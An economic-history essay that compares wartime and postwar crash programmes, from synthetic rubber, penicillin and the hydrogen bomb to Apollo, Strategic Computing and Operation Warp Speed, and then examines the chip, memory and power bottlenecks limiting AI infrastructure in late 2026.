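Chemists already knew how to make a synthetic replacement for natural rubber, and the Soviet Union had been producing synthetic rubber for more than ten years. GR-S was the American version of Germany's Buna S, made by joining three parts of butadiene, a gas, to one part of styrene. Factories already made styrene commercially, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so there was no existing supply to divert and little experience of making it in bulk.

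The government had the outline of a programme by November 1940, based on proposals from Standard Oil of New Jersey. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies, cancelled it in February 1941. He did not want to pay for expensive plants unless there was an extraordinary emergency, and he thought the country had enough natural rubber for three years. A month later he offered to fund four small plants to practise joining the two ingredients, but he provided nothing for butadiene. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building a butadiene plant. The country was short of factories in 1942 largely because Jones had refused to pay for them.

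In August 1942 Roosevelt appointed a committee to examine the rubber shortage. Its members were the financier Bernard Baruch, Karl Compton, and James Conant, who was also helping to run the bomb project. Their *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (1942) calculated that stocks and imports would provide 631,000 tons by the start of 1944. The armed forces, exports and other essential users needed 842,000 tons, even with no tyres for the country's 27 million cars. Synthetic rubber had to supply the missing 211,000 tons. The committee recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and petrol rationing in every state, including those with plenty of petrol, because driving less was the surest way to save tyres.

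The committee also wanted officials to stop changing the plans. Several companies were promoting newer processes, and the committee thought some of these processes would probably be better. But none would produce more rubber in 1943, so it told the future head of the programme to "bull the present program through."

The committee was less sure about standard designs. Four large rubber companies had each designed a plant for the final step, in which butadiene and styrene combine. In May 1942 the government agency in charge chose a single design for all new plants, mainly to save scarce materials. The design was a compromise between four groups of engineers, and nobody had yet run a plant built to it. The committee recommended finishing one standard plant as fast as possible to find the design's faults, and letting the four companies use their own designs for some of the later expansion.

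ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) describes companies, universities and the government sharing patents on a scale that would be unthinkable today. The sharing started slowly. Under an agreement of July 1942, only the government agency could pass on the four big companies' methods of compounding (mixing the new rubber with the other ingredients of a tyre). The agency released them only after six weeks of pressure from the War Production Board. The Soviet Union had offered to exchange information in February, and the committee could find no good reason for officials' failure to accept.

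The committee expected 400,000 tons of Buna S in 1943 if construction stayed on schedule, and less than 200,000 if it ran four months late. The plants opened late and produced 182,000 tons. This is unusually direct evidence of a capacity limit, because the committee had identified the scarce input in advance and roughly predicted how much output a delay would lose.

### Alcohol, petroleum and aviation fuel

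Manufacturers could make butadiene from alcohol or petroleum. Standard Oil's original plan used only petroleum, which suited the company because it wanted to sell its refinery by-products. In 1942, after grain alcohol proved more plentiful than officials had thought, the government added alcohol plants. By September, the planned plants could make enough butadiene for 705,000 tons of Buna S a year. About a third of that rubber, 242,000 tons, would use butadiene made from alcohol.

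The alcohol plants were far more useful than that share suggests. The three large ones all opened in 1943 and produced well above their rated capacity, while the three largest petroleum plants did not open until 1944 and stayed below theirs. By the end of June 1944, alcohol had supplied 321,370 of the 425,360 long tons of butadiene produced, or 76%.

Field concludes that making butadiene from alcohol from the outset would have been cheaper and faster, and that the United States may not have needed butadiene from petroleum to win the war. The alcohol plants were simpler and needed fewer boilers, pumps, heat exchangers and valves, and the country had large grain surpluses left over from the Depression. Petroleum was the cheaper raw material in the long run, but this mattered little in 1943.

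Competition with aviation fuel complicates the comparison. Refineries could turn butylene, a gas they produced when breaking down crude oil, into either butadiene or ingredients for high-octane aircraft petrol. The rubber and aviation fuel programmes also competed for the same refinery equipment. Both had high priority ratings, so the ratings did little to settle disputes between them. Harold Ickes, who was responsible for petroleum, resented the rubber programme's claims and sometimes overrode them. The committee thought there was enough butylene for both programmes if one official coordinated them.

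Field suspects that this conflict led officials to equip the alcohol plants before the petroleum plants. If so, the alcohol plants started early partly because they had priority, and not only because their design was simpler. A programme based entirely on alcohol would also have competed with explosives factories for alcohol. The committee was worried enough about this to recommend new distilleries with a capacity of 100 million gallons a year. Even so, the difference in results is so large that the emphasis on petroleum looks like a mistake for a country that needed tyres by 1943.

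### After the rubber plants opened

GR-S output almost quadrupled in 1944, but American consumption of all rubber rose by only 45%. One reason was that factories had to mix GR-S with natural rubber for most products, and could not use it at all in aircraft tyres. These mixtures also took up to a third more labour to process.

From January to August 1944, a shortage of milling machinery limited how much rubber factories could turn into goods. The factories then ran short of workers and, in early 1945, of carbon black, a powder that strengthens tyres. The stock of natural rubber fell to 94,000 tons at the end of 1944, while synthetic rubber that nobody could use piled up. The bottleneck had moved to other inputs, and some of the new capacity was useless until their supply increased.

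Field uses this to attack the popular description of the programme as a miracle. According to a Library of Congress guide, *Technical Reports and Standards*, the economist Robert Solo had already told the Senate in the 1950s that the programme had been a wasteful tug of war between oil companies and officials without technical training.

Field's preferred alternative was to buy more natural rubber before the war. He calculates that buying and storing as much as the synthetic programme later produced, 1.34 million tons, would have cost about $780 million. Building the 51 synthetic plants and running them for two years cost almost $2.2 billion. His estimate assumes a price of 20 cents a pound, which seems low for an extra purchase larger than all American rubber imports in 1941. Even at twice that price, the stockpile would have cost about $1.4 billion. Ships may have been a bigger problem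 than money, since they were already scarce in 1941.

Nearly all the growth in synthetic rubber therefore came from building more factories. Better methods helped a little. The committee reported, for instance, that during its few weeks of work manufacturers had learned to mill and mix butyl, another synthetic rubber, twice as fast. The choice between known methods mattered more, because it determined how soon the factories opened.

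### Penicillin and the problem of growing mould

Penicillin, a substance produced by a mould, kills bacteria. Alexander Fleming noticed its effect in London in 1928, but he could not purify it. A team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified it, and in May 1940 they showed that it protected mice from a lethal infection. In February 1941 they gave it to Albert Alexander, a policeman dying of an infection. He improved for several days, then relapsed and died after the supply ran out.

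The Oxford team grew the mould on the surface of a liquid, where it could get air. This method, called surface culture, needs many shallow vessels and yields very little penicillin. British industry was busy with the war, so in July 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States for help. Officials sent them to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, where, according to Hektoen International (2024), the head of fermentation promised full cooperation on the afternoon they arrived.

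The laboratory first found a better food for the mould. Andrew Moyer, working with Heatley, added corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service, this raised yields tenfold, and adding milk sugar doubled them again. Four companies agreed to attempt large-scale production, but by March 1942 they had made only enough penicillin to treat one patient.

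The larger gains came from growing the mould throughout a deep tank instead of on a surface. Workers pumped air into the liquid and kept it moving, so output depended on the volume of the tank rather than the area of the trays. This method needed a strain that grew well when submerged. Researchers searched worldwide and found the best one on a rotting cantaloupe in Peoria, then altered it with X-rays. The government laboratory gave its methods and samples of the strain to companies and other researchers.

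Merck, Squibb and Pfizer agreed in 1942 to share research and production information. Pfizer opened the best-known plant in March 1944. National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy* describes it as a converted ice factory in Brooklyn with 14 tanks of 9,000 gallons each. Julius Bonello writes that penicillin was by then the War Department's second priority, after the atomic bomb. He puts total American production up to June 1943 at 400 million units. By the Normandy landings a year later, he writes, the rate was about 100 billion units a month.

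Treating a severe case of blood poisoning took about a million units of penicillin, according to Time's wartime report *Penicillin Production*. The first 400 million units would therefore have treated about 400 such patients, and the output of 1945 about seven million. Production still lagged behind demand when the report appeared, because doctors kept finding new uses for the drug.

### How much came from tanks, and how much from ideas?

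The output of a penicillin plant is the product of three numbers:

output = tank volume × batches per year × penicillin per gallon

Penicillin output depended on the capacity of the fermentation vessels, the number of batches grown in a given time, and the yield per litre. Only vessel capacity is plant in the ordinary sense. A better strain or medium raises the yield. Time reported that growing the mould in tanks had cut its minimum growth cycle from six days to three, which doubles the number of batches possible in a given time.

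If the gains from corn steep liquor (10 times), milk sugar (2 times) and the shorter cycle (2 times) multiply, together they raise output 40-fold from the same volume, before counting the better strains. Without them, Pfizer would have needed 560 tanks in Brooklyn to match what it could make with 14. This is a rough estimate, because researchers measured the gains in different conditions, and the old strain might not have grown in a deep tank at all.

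The same arithmetic cannot separate the effects of better methods and added equipment on growth between 1943 and 1945, because the better medium dates from 1941 and companies were installing tanks and changing strains at the same time. Prices provide some evidence that methods kept improving. Time reported that the tank method had helped to cut the price of penicillin by nearly 85%, and buying more flasks alone would have been unlikely to lower it that much.

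Penicillin production was therefore limited by a lack of both capacity and ideas, and the two shortages were hard to separate. Everybody involved knew what they wanted to make and had a method that worked on a small scale, but they didn't know how to make a lot of it. K-25's barrier was a similar problem, except that the barrier was useless until it was good enough, while each improvement in the mould or its food immediately produced more of the drug. A new strain was also easy to copy, because a company could grow as much as it wanted from a sample without waiting for anybody to build a machine.

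### The attempt to make penicillin without mould

While the fermentation plants expanded, British and American chemists were trying to make penicillin from simpler chemicals. This seemed sensible because the drug industry already made some vitamins this way, and a successful synthesis would have avoided the mould's low yields. The prospect of synthesis also gave companies a reason to hesitate over building fermentation plants, which a cheap synthetic drug could have made obsolete.

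To synthesise penicillin, chemists first had to work out its structure, which they disagreed about for most of the war. In 1945 Dorothy Hodgkin, who studied crystals with X-rays at Oxford, showed that the molecule contains an unusual ring of four atoms. The ring is strained and breaks easily, so the standard reactions of the time were too harsh for it. John Sheehan, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not achieve a practical laboratory synthesis until 1957.

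Adding laboratories and chemists did not solve the problem of synthesising penicillin during the war, so a lack of ideas limited synthesis much more clearly than it limited any part of fermentation. This did not hold up supply, because fermentation worked instead. If the government had relied on synthesis alone, the troops who landed in Normandy would have had no penicillin.

### Better methods in factories already at full stretch

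The history of penicillin suggests that a shortage of capacity can lead people to find better methods. Economists have long noticed that factories become more productive as they make more, often citing wartime aircraft as an example. But the government tended to send orders to the plants it expected to deliver fastest, so a plant's improvement could have been the cause of its larger orders rather than the result.

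Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found a way to separate the two. He used monthly government records of 61 aircraft plants making 83 models, in 204 combinations of plant and model. When commanders wanted more bombers, orders rose across bomber plants, whether or not a particular plant was doing well. For each production line, he therefore used national output of the same broad type of aircraft, excluding that line, to isolate changes in demand unrelated to the line's own efficiency.

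A 1% rise in demand increased output per hour of work by about a third of a percent within a year. The effect was about the same after allowing for floor space and extra shifts. Plants that had been using their buildings and machines most intensively at the start of the war gained 60% more in output per hour than the others, and about twice as much after allowing for floor space and shifts. These plants switched from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines, passed more work to subcontractors, and did better at keeping absenteeism down.

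The comparison between busier and less busy plants is weaker evidence than the main result, because plants were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The busier plants were older, for example, although adjusting for age made the difference between the groups slightly larger. These estimates come from the working paper. *Learning by necessity*, the later version by Ilzetzki in the *American Economic Review*, has the same main conclusions.

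If the estimate also holds for large changes, a plant whose orders doubled would have produced about 26% more per hour and needed about 59% more hours. Better methods would have met roughly a third of the extra demand, and more labour the rest. This gain is substantial, but it comes from plants that were already making aircraft. The rubber programme could not improve this way in 1942 because its large butadiene plants did not exist yet.

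Wartime spending on research had slower effects. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied how funding from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency through which Vannevar Bush ran much of the government's wartime science, affected later innovation across the country. They used data on all the inventions the agency funded. The funding helped to create local technology clusters, with more high-tech businesses and jobs, and shifted American invention towards the fields the agency had supported. Gross and Sampat attribute these effects, which lasted until at least the 1970s, to the advantages of having related work close together and to self-reinforcing growth. Their results suggest that money can increase a country's capacity to produce ideas, but most of the benefit they measured came after the war.

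## Did large programmes after 1945 meet the same limit?

After the war, American governments paid for other large technical programmes, usually with a deadline and several stages of work running at once. Four of them turned out very differently. The hydrogen bomb was delayed until researchers found a key idea. Researchers in Strategic Computing, a military programme to build intelligent machines, never found the ideas they needed. Apollo and the COVID-19 vaccine programme began with most of the science settled, and the work was in engineering, manufacturing and testing.

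| Programme | Dates | Spending | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | 1946 to first test in November 1952 | Part of the nuclear weapons budget | No workable design until 1951 |
| Apollo | 1961 to first landing in July 1969 | About $25 billion | Engineering and testing |
| Strategic Computing | 1983 to 1993 | About $1 billion | No general method for machine intelligence |
| Operation Warp Speed | May 2020 to first vaccinations that December | About $13 billion by the end of 2020 | Clinical trials, then manufacturing |

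### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, which joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. Its fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Deuterium is fairly cheap, but tritium has to be made in reactors. The two fuse only at extremely high temperatures, so a fission bomb has to ignite them.

Edward Teller's original design, the "classical Super", would use a fission bomb to ignite a mixture of tritium and deuterium, which would then ignite a much larger quantity of liquid deuterium. According to *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (Bethe, 1952), Teller's group believed in 1946 that the deuterium would probably keep burning once lit, and that a bomb made mainly of cheap materials could release as much energy as 1,000 fission bombs. The group thought the hardest part would be reaching the ignition temperature.

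Los Alamos cut back work on the hydrogen bomb after the summer of 1947. Nobody had an idea likely to produce a weapon soon, and the laboratory needed its few scientists to improve fission bombs. After the Soviet test of August 1949, President Truman ordered a full-scale effort, which began in January 1950.

The extra effort soon showed that the design was wrong. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and an assistant recalculated how much tritium the bomb needed, and the figure was so high that the programme looked uneconomic. That summer he and Enrico Fermi calculated that pure deuterium would probably not burn at all. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026) explains that the design kept failing because it lost too much energy compared with what fusion produced. Bethe judged that by the end of 1950 every important point of the 1946 programme had proved wrong. Klaus Fuchs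 gave the Soviet Union an implosion design that was useful because it worked. He had also known about the assumptions behind the 1946 programme, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), but Bethe thought a Soviet programme based on them would have failed too.

The solution came partly by accident. For a fusion experiment planned for spring 1951, Los Alamos chose, from several methods, to ignite the fuel with radiation from a fission bomb. The radiation compressed the fuel as well as heating it, which led the theorists to study fusion at high densities. Separately, to save fissile material, Ulam suggested using one fission bomb to compress the material of another. Teller saw how to combine these ideas in a fusion weapon. Bethe dates Ulam's suggestion to December 1950, while the American Nuclear Society dates his two-stage design to February 1951. Kenneth Ford, a physicist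 who worked on the project, describes Ulam and Teller's feud over the credit in documents published by the National Security Archive (2015).

Bethe concluded that the invention "could probably not have been accelerated by harder work." He was answering complaints that the programme had moved too slowly, so he had a motive to say this. His own account suggests that effort helped a little. The lucky choice of ignition method came from preparing an experiment, and Bethe found it remarkable that the idea arrived so soon after full-scale work resumed. Truman's order put more people in a position to have the idea, though it could not guarantee that anyone would.

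Progress was fast once they had the idea. Scientists and officials backed the new design in June 1951, and Los Alamos proposed a full-scale test for November 1952. Teller wanted it four to six months sooner. In March 1952 the theorists ran into a problem that forced a major redesign, which they finished just in time for November. Bethe thought the test would very probably have failed on Teller's schedule.

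By then, computing had become an important limit. Bethe credited the pace of the work to fast computers that had not existed a year earlier. *Igniting the Light Elements* (Fitzpatrick 1999), a history of the hydrogen bomb project, also treats shortages of tritium, fissile material and staff as serious problems. A lack of ideas was therefore not the project's only limit, although relieving those shortages in 1948 would only have helped Los Alamos build a bomb that didn't work.

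Congress approved a large expansion of nuclear production in October 1950, when the Korean War had also increased demand for ordinary atomic bombs. The expansion included five reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina to make plutonium and tritium. The tritium was for a hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to build. According to the Savannah River Site, construction began in 1951 and the first reactor started in 1953, too late to contribute to the first hydrogen bomb test.

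That first device, as designed in May 1952, weighed 80 tons, far too much for a practical weapon. Bethe expected a usable weapon to take at least another year and a half. Building an arsenal would require the new plants.

### Apollo

Apollo fits the production account much better. Engineers already understood the physics of rockets and orbits when John F. Kennedy announced the goal of a moon landing in May 1961, and astronauts landed eight years later. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) contrast Apollo with the history of computing they recount. Apollo's managers had to make more than seven million parts work together, but those parts were "in hand or within reach." If one fell behind, managers could usually correct the problem by spending more on it.

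Apollo's worst delay came from a fire in January 1967 that killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA redesigned the spacecraft, and the first crew did not fly until October 1968, about 20 months later than planned. The delay was caused by bad engineering and inadequate testing rather than a lack of scientific knowledge.

Apollo's guidance computer also helped create the integrated circuit industry. Its designers chose these chips, each of which combines several electronic components, when few companies made them. By a commonly quoted estimate, the computer took about 60% of American output in 1963. An order that size in 1944 would have taken parts away from other programmes. In the 1960s, manufacturers had several years to expand, few other customers, and a buyer willing to pay high prices while they learned to make reliable chips. The average price of an integrated circuit fell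 from about $50 in 1962 to less than $3 in 1968. Apollo was only partly responsible, since the Minuteman missile programme was also buying large numbers of chips.

### Strategic Computing

By the early 1980s, according to War on the Rocks, a defence website, computing power was clearly the main obstacle to progress in AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, started the Strategic Computing Initiative in the belief that it could remove that obstacle. DARPA's planners believed that better chips, new computer designs and AI software were all ready for rapid progress and would produce intelligent machines if developed together. Fear of a similar Japanese programme helped them get funding from Congress.

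DARPA promised three military products: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system for planning naval battles. All three needed expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, an early medical system, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules running at 12,000 a second, and a general system that people could adapt to any subject. It hired two small companies to build one, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, the second of which had not yet finished a product of any kind.

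The computers arrived ahead of schedule. DARPA had aimed for a gigaflop, a billion calculations a second, by 1992. In March 1991 Thinking Machines, which DARPA supported, claimed a record of 5.2 gigaflops, and two months later a computer Intel had developed for DARPA reached 8.6. But the general expert system never appeared. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought that expert systems relied on clever programming for one subject at a time and had no general principles behind them. He told the two companies working on expert systems not to expect further support. Roland and Shiman agree that nobody could have built a general expert system with what was understood at the time.

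*ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, makes the stronger claim that AI in the 1980s had nowhere near enough computing power to do anything useful, and no methods that could have used more. If so, supplying only one of the two could not have helped.

The review argues that the technology failed because it was too hard, and dismisses most of the case for blaming management and budget cuts. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management plan on the programme, none entirely successful. Its directors kept changing, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 disrupted the work. But other parts of the programme did well under the same managers, which supports the review. In speech recognition, where researchers had new statistical methods, a system called Sphinx could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy by 1989. Software for planning military transport helped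 the Army move troops from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Computer vision, which the driverless vehicle depended on, made much less progress, and DARPA cancelled the vehicle.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that DARPA started its Strategic Computing programme too early, with a very primitive understanding of what general machine intelligence would involve. That seems right, although the programme was too small to show what a crash programme would have done. It spent about $100 million a year, and its total cost, adjusted for inflation, was less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's. More money would have bought faster computers, but it is much less clear what DARPA could have bought to improve expert systems.

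### Operation Warp Speed

Companies had COVID-19 vaccines to test before the American crash programme began. Researchers started exploratory work in January 2020, and the first clinical trials were under way by the end of March. The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, run jointly by its health and defence departments, on 15 May. Its goal was 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021.

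Trials took up most of the wait for the first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), companies saved time by combining trial phases or running them at once. Some did animal studies alongside human trials or reused data from earlier vaccines of the same type. But they all tested safety on a small group before starting large trials. The two vaccines authorised in December 2020, from Moderna and from Pfizer and BioNTech, first needed about two months of monitoring after people received their doses. Both were about 95% effective.

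During this wait, the companies had a product and could make it, but they didn't know if it worked. The delay therefore wasn't caused by a shortage of factories or, in the usual sense, of ideas. More money couldn't shorten the two months needed to watch for side effects, but it let other work continue in the meantime. Companies began large-scale manufacturing during the trials, and in some cases the government took the financial risk. Groves had made a similar bet when he built K-25 before anyone had a working barrier.

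Manufacturing then determined how quickly most people could get a vaccine. By the end of January 2021, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. They were short of suitable factories, and one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually shipped within a week. Trained workers were also scarce, so officials asked the military to lend 16 people to check quality at two plants, and helped foreign engineers get visas so they could install equipment.

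The government also returned to priority ratings, and by December 2020 it had put them on 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act. As in wartime, a rating could move a company up the queue without adding to the supply. Other measures did add capacity. Army engineers oversaw the expansion of vaccine plants, and officials helped one company find another manufacturer.

Some of the skilled help was temporary. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) found that the health department, which took over the whole effort at the start of 2022, had not dealt with the loss of specialists from the defence department.

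### The programmes people remember

Levin and Maas expect that a large engineering effort will probably be what finally produces artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. Their precedents are all projects that succeeded this way: the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and two large physics instruments. They also give the cost of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor then still under construction, but do not include it among the precedents.

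A list like this makes money look more effective than it is. Suppose governments start 20 crash programmes. In 8 of them the basic science is settled, and 7 succeed. In the other 12 it isn't, and only 1 succeeds. A historian who studies only the 8 successes will find that 7 were mainly a matter of engineering and production, and may conclude that heavy spending usually works, even though it worked in only 8 of the 20 programmes. An official deciding whether to fund a new programme mostly needs to know whether the science is settled, because programmes with settled science succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 8% for the rest.

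Levin and Maas partly allow for this in a footnote that mentions Strategic Computing, and they say their argument would matter even if nine out of ten such attempts came too early. Their list supports the claim that large projects often end in a long period of engineering, but it cannot show how often heavy spending gets a project to that point.

Failures are also easier to forget, because few people write books about them. DARPA quietly moved the Strategic Computing money into high-performance computing, and Congress never asked what the original programme had achieved. The agency commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but withdrew its support before they had finished. They suggest that perhaps 85% of what DARPA attempts fails, which is reasonable for an agency that takes big risks.

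Ord compares all five wartime bomb programmes, including the ones that failed, which avoids part of the problem. But all five countries were pursuing a weapon that turned out to be possible. The HIV vaccine is a harsher comparison, because drug companies have worked on one since the 1980s, with factories, money and an obvious need, and still have none on the market.

It is also hard to say whether the science was ready without knowing how the programme ended. The rubber committee of 1942 had written down the recipe before the plants opened, so the rubber programme is a fairly clear case. DARPA's planners were also confident in 1983, but they were wrong. In late 1950 the hydrogen bomb would have looked like another failure. Bethe thought that year's calculations would have led nearly any scientist to give up, and only Teller's stubbornness kept the work going until somebody had a better idea.

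## What limits the building of AI infrastructure in late 2026?

AI companies are spending as if they already knew what to build. OpenAI's latest projection is that it will spend about $750 billion on computing power through 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*. To spend that much, the company needs chips, memory, buildings and electricity from suppliers that are expanding at very different speeds. An accelerator takes about four months to make once the factories have room for it, while a large gas turbine ordered in late 2026 may not arrive until 2031.

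| Step | Main suppliers | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machine | ASML | A year or more |
| Leading-edge logic chip | TSMC, with about 90% | Four months; two to three years for a new factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Months; two to three years for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with close to 90% | Two months |
| Large transformer | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and others | Two to four years |
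| Large gas turbine | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | About five years |
| Grid connection | The local network operator | Several years in crowded areas |

### From wafer to accelerator

An accelerator starts as a disc of silicon, called a wafer, on which a lithography machine prints circuit patterns with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. Most of these machines go to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other companies.

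Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares how concentrated these markets are, using an index that competition authorities apply to mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share, so a market with a single supplier scores 10,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

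| Market | Score | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |

A high score means that supply growth depends on very few companies deciding to expand. It doesn't prove there is a shortage, since a monopolist can have idle machines.

The finished logic chip does the calculations, but it is useless without a fast supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips. Advanced packaging joins these stacks and the logic chip into a working accelerator. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring.

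Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chip production. To double their output, they would have needed about 24% of the logic production but more than 180% of the packaging and memory. More lithography machines would therefore have done little to increase the supply of AI chips that year.

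The researchers had to estimate the number of chips by dividing each company's chip revenue by estimated prices. They then used chip sizes and failure rates to calculate how many wafers those chips had needed. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so they relied on industry estimates. The gap between 12% and 90% is so wide that it would remain even if any of these figures were far off.

The 90% figure for packaging is better evidence of a shortage than the 90% figure for memory. For packaging, Epoch AI compared the designers' use with what the lines could produce, so the lines were nearly full. For memory, it compared their use with the value of all the HBM sold. Almost nobody else buys HBM, so the four designers would have taken most of it even during a glut. Evidence that HBM was scarce has to come from prices and order books.

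The other 88% of logic production had buyers too. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) reported that leading-edge processes were in tight supply in the third quarter of 2025, because makers of expensive phones also wanted them. AI companies could outbid phone makers for some of that production, but they could not gain much packaging capacity this way because other buyers had little of it.

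Packaging capacity has since grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's sources, CoWoS capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Counterpoint Research expected 100,000 by the end of 2026. Based on the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, and would grow 1.4-fold in 2026 if Counterpoint's forecast holds.

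The supply of logic chips has probably tightened since then. Nvidia's 2025 accelerators used older processes than the chips in the best phones, but AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation chip use the newer 3-nanometre process, so they compete directly with phone chips for manufacturing capacity. The 12% figure averages several processes, so it probably understates AI's current share of the newest one.

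### Memory

The shortage of HBM has spread to ordinary memory because the same factories make both. A wafer of HBM holds only about a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary memory, partly because the chips need extra space for the connections that run through the stack. Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a month, and each can hold either three units of ordinary memory or one unit of HBM. If the factory switches 20 wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, its ordinary output falls from 300 units to 240, and it gains only 20 units of HBM. Its total output falls by 13%, although it still processes 100 wafers.

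AI companies have had priority for the remaining supply. The Indian Express reports that long-term deals have reserved much of the world's memory output for data centres, raising the price of phones and laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2026 that memory prices had gone up "like 5x, 7x, something like that", according to GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy a lot of RAM for their own computer"*.

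That figure is loose and comes from a buyer, but the sellers' accounts are consistent with it. Fakti.bg reports that Micron's revenue in the last quarter of its 2026 financial year was 379% higher than a year earlier. No memory maker can increase its factory output nearly fivefold in a year, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices. Micron has already contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for the 2027 financial year, and its managers won't say when supply will catch up with demand. SK Hynix has warned that the shortage could last to 2030. It benefits from saying so, because customers who expect years of shortage sign longer contracts at higher prices, but customers have been signing such contracts.

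Memory is also the largest part of an accelerator's production cost. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. These shares show which price increases AI companies will notice but, like the Manhattan Project's budget, they can't show which input was holding up production.

Akimitsu argues that a rise in the price of a scarce input barely changes the cost of the product, so the real danger is losing the input altogether. That is true of gallium, a metal that chip factories need in tiny amounts and that comes almost entirely from one country, but it is plainly wrong for HBM. Even so, AI companies can pay far more for memory than phone makers can. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent roughly $53 billion on components in all of 2025. Nvidia alone took in slightly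 more than twice that in the third quarter of its latest financial year. With revenue that high, expensive memory cuts into profits long before it makes an accelerator not worth building.

### Why memory makers expand cautiously

The companies that could end the shortage remember losing money the last time they had too much capacity. Demand for phones and computers fell after the pandemic, when new capacity was already coming into use. Micron's annual revenue halved, from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023, and it lost $5.8 billion that year. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023.

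Memory is prone to such slumps because most of its cost is in the factory. Once a company has built one, it earns more by running it and selling at low prices than by leaving it idle, so prices can fall for a long time before anyone cuts production. Each company is also exposed to the others' decisions, since all three suffer if they all expand to serve the same customers.

An invented example shows how confident a memory maker must be in future demand before it builds a factory. A new factory costs $20 billion. It will earn $35 billion over its life if demand holds, and $5 billion if there is another slump. The owner breaks even on average if the chance of demand holding is 50%. At 60%, the expected gain is only $3 billion, and the owner could easily lose that much on its existing factories, because the extra output would lower the price of everything they make. An AI company that goes without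 memory may lose far more than $3 billion, but the memory maker doesn't bear that loss.

Buyers can change the calculation by taking on some of the risk. If the customer pays $5 billion in advance and forfeits it in a slump, the factory then earns $10 billion in a slump and needs only a 40% chance of avoiding one to break even. Long contracts also shift risk to the buyer if they fix the quantity and price, and if the buyer stays solvent in a slump.

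### Power

The electricity shortages that limit AI are local rather than worldwide. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). But a single site can need as much power as a city, in a place where the lines and substations can't deliver it. Companies can sometimes plan a large power station faster than the high-voltage line to carry its output, because the line crosses many people's land and needs permits along the way.

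In parts of West London, the electricity grid was so congested that from 2022 network operators warned some housing developers they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Data centres along the M4 motorway contributed to the congestion, as did population growth and the switch to electric heating and cars. In Ireland, data centres' share of national electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and existing contracts could raise it to 31% by 2034. The Irish regulator now requires new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match the power they want to draw.

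Rules like Ireland's help the grid, but they can move developers from the queue for grid connections to the queue for gas turbines. A company that cannot get a connection in time often generates its own electricity from gas, and so do utilities that need more power for their data centre customers. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the large turbines. In July 2026 GE Vernova was talking about delivery in 2031. UA.News' *SoftBank lost more than $3 billion on gas turbine orders*, which relays a TechCrunch report, also describes waiting lists that run into the early 2030s.

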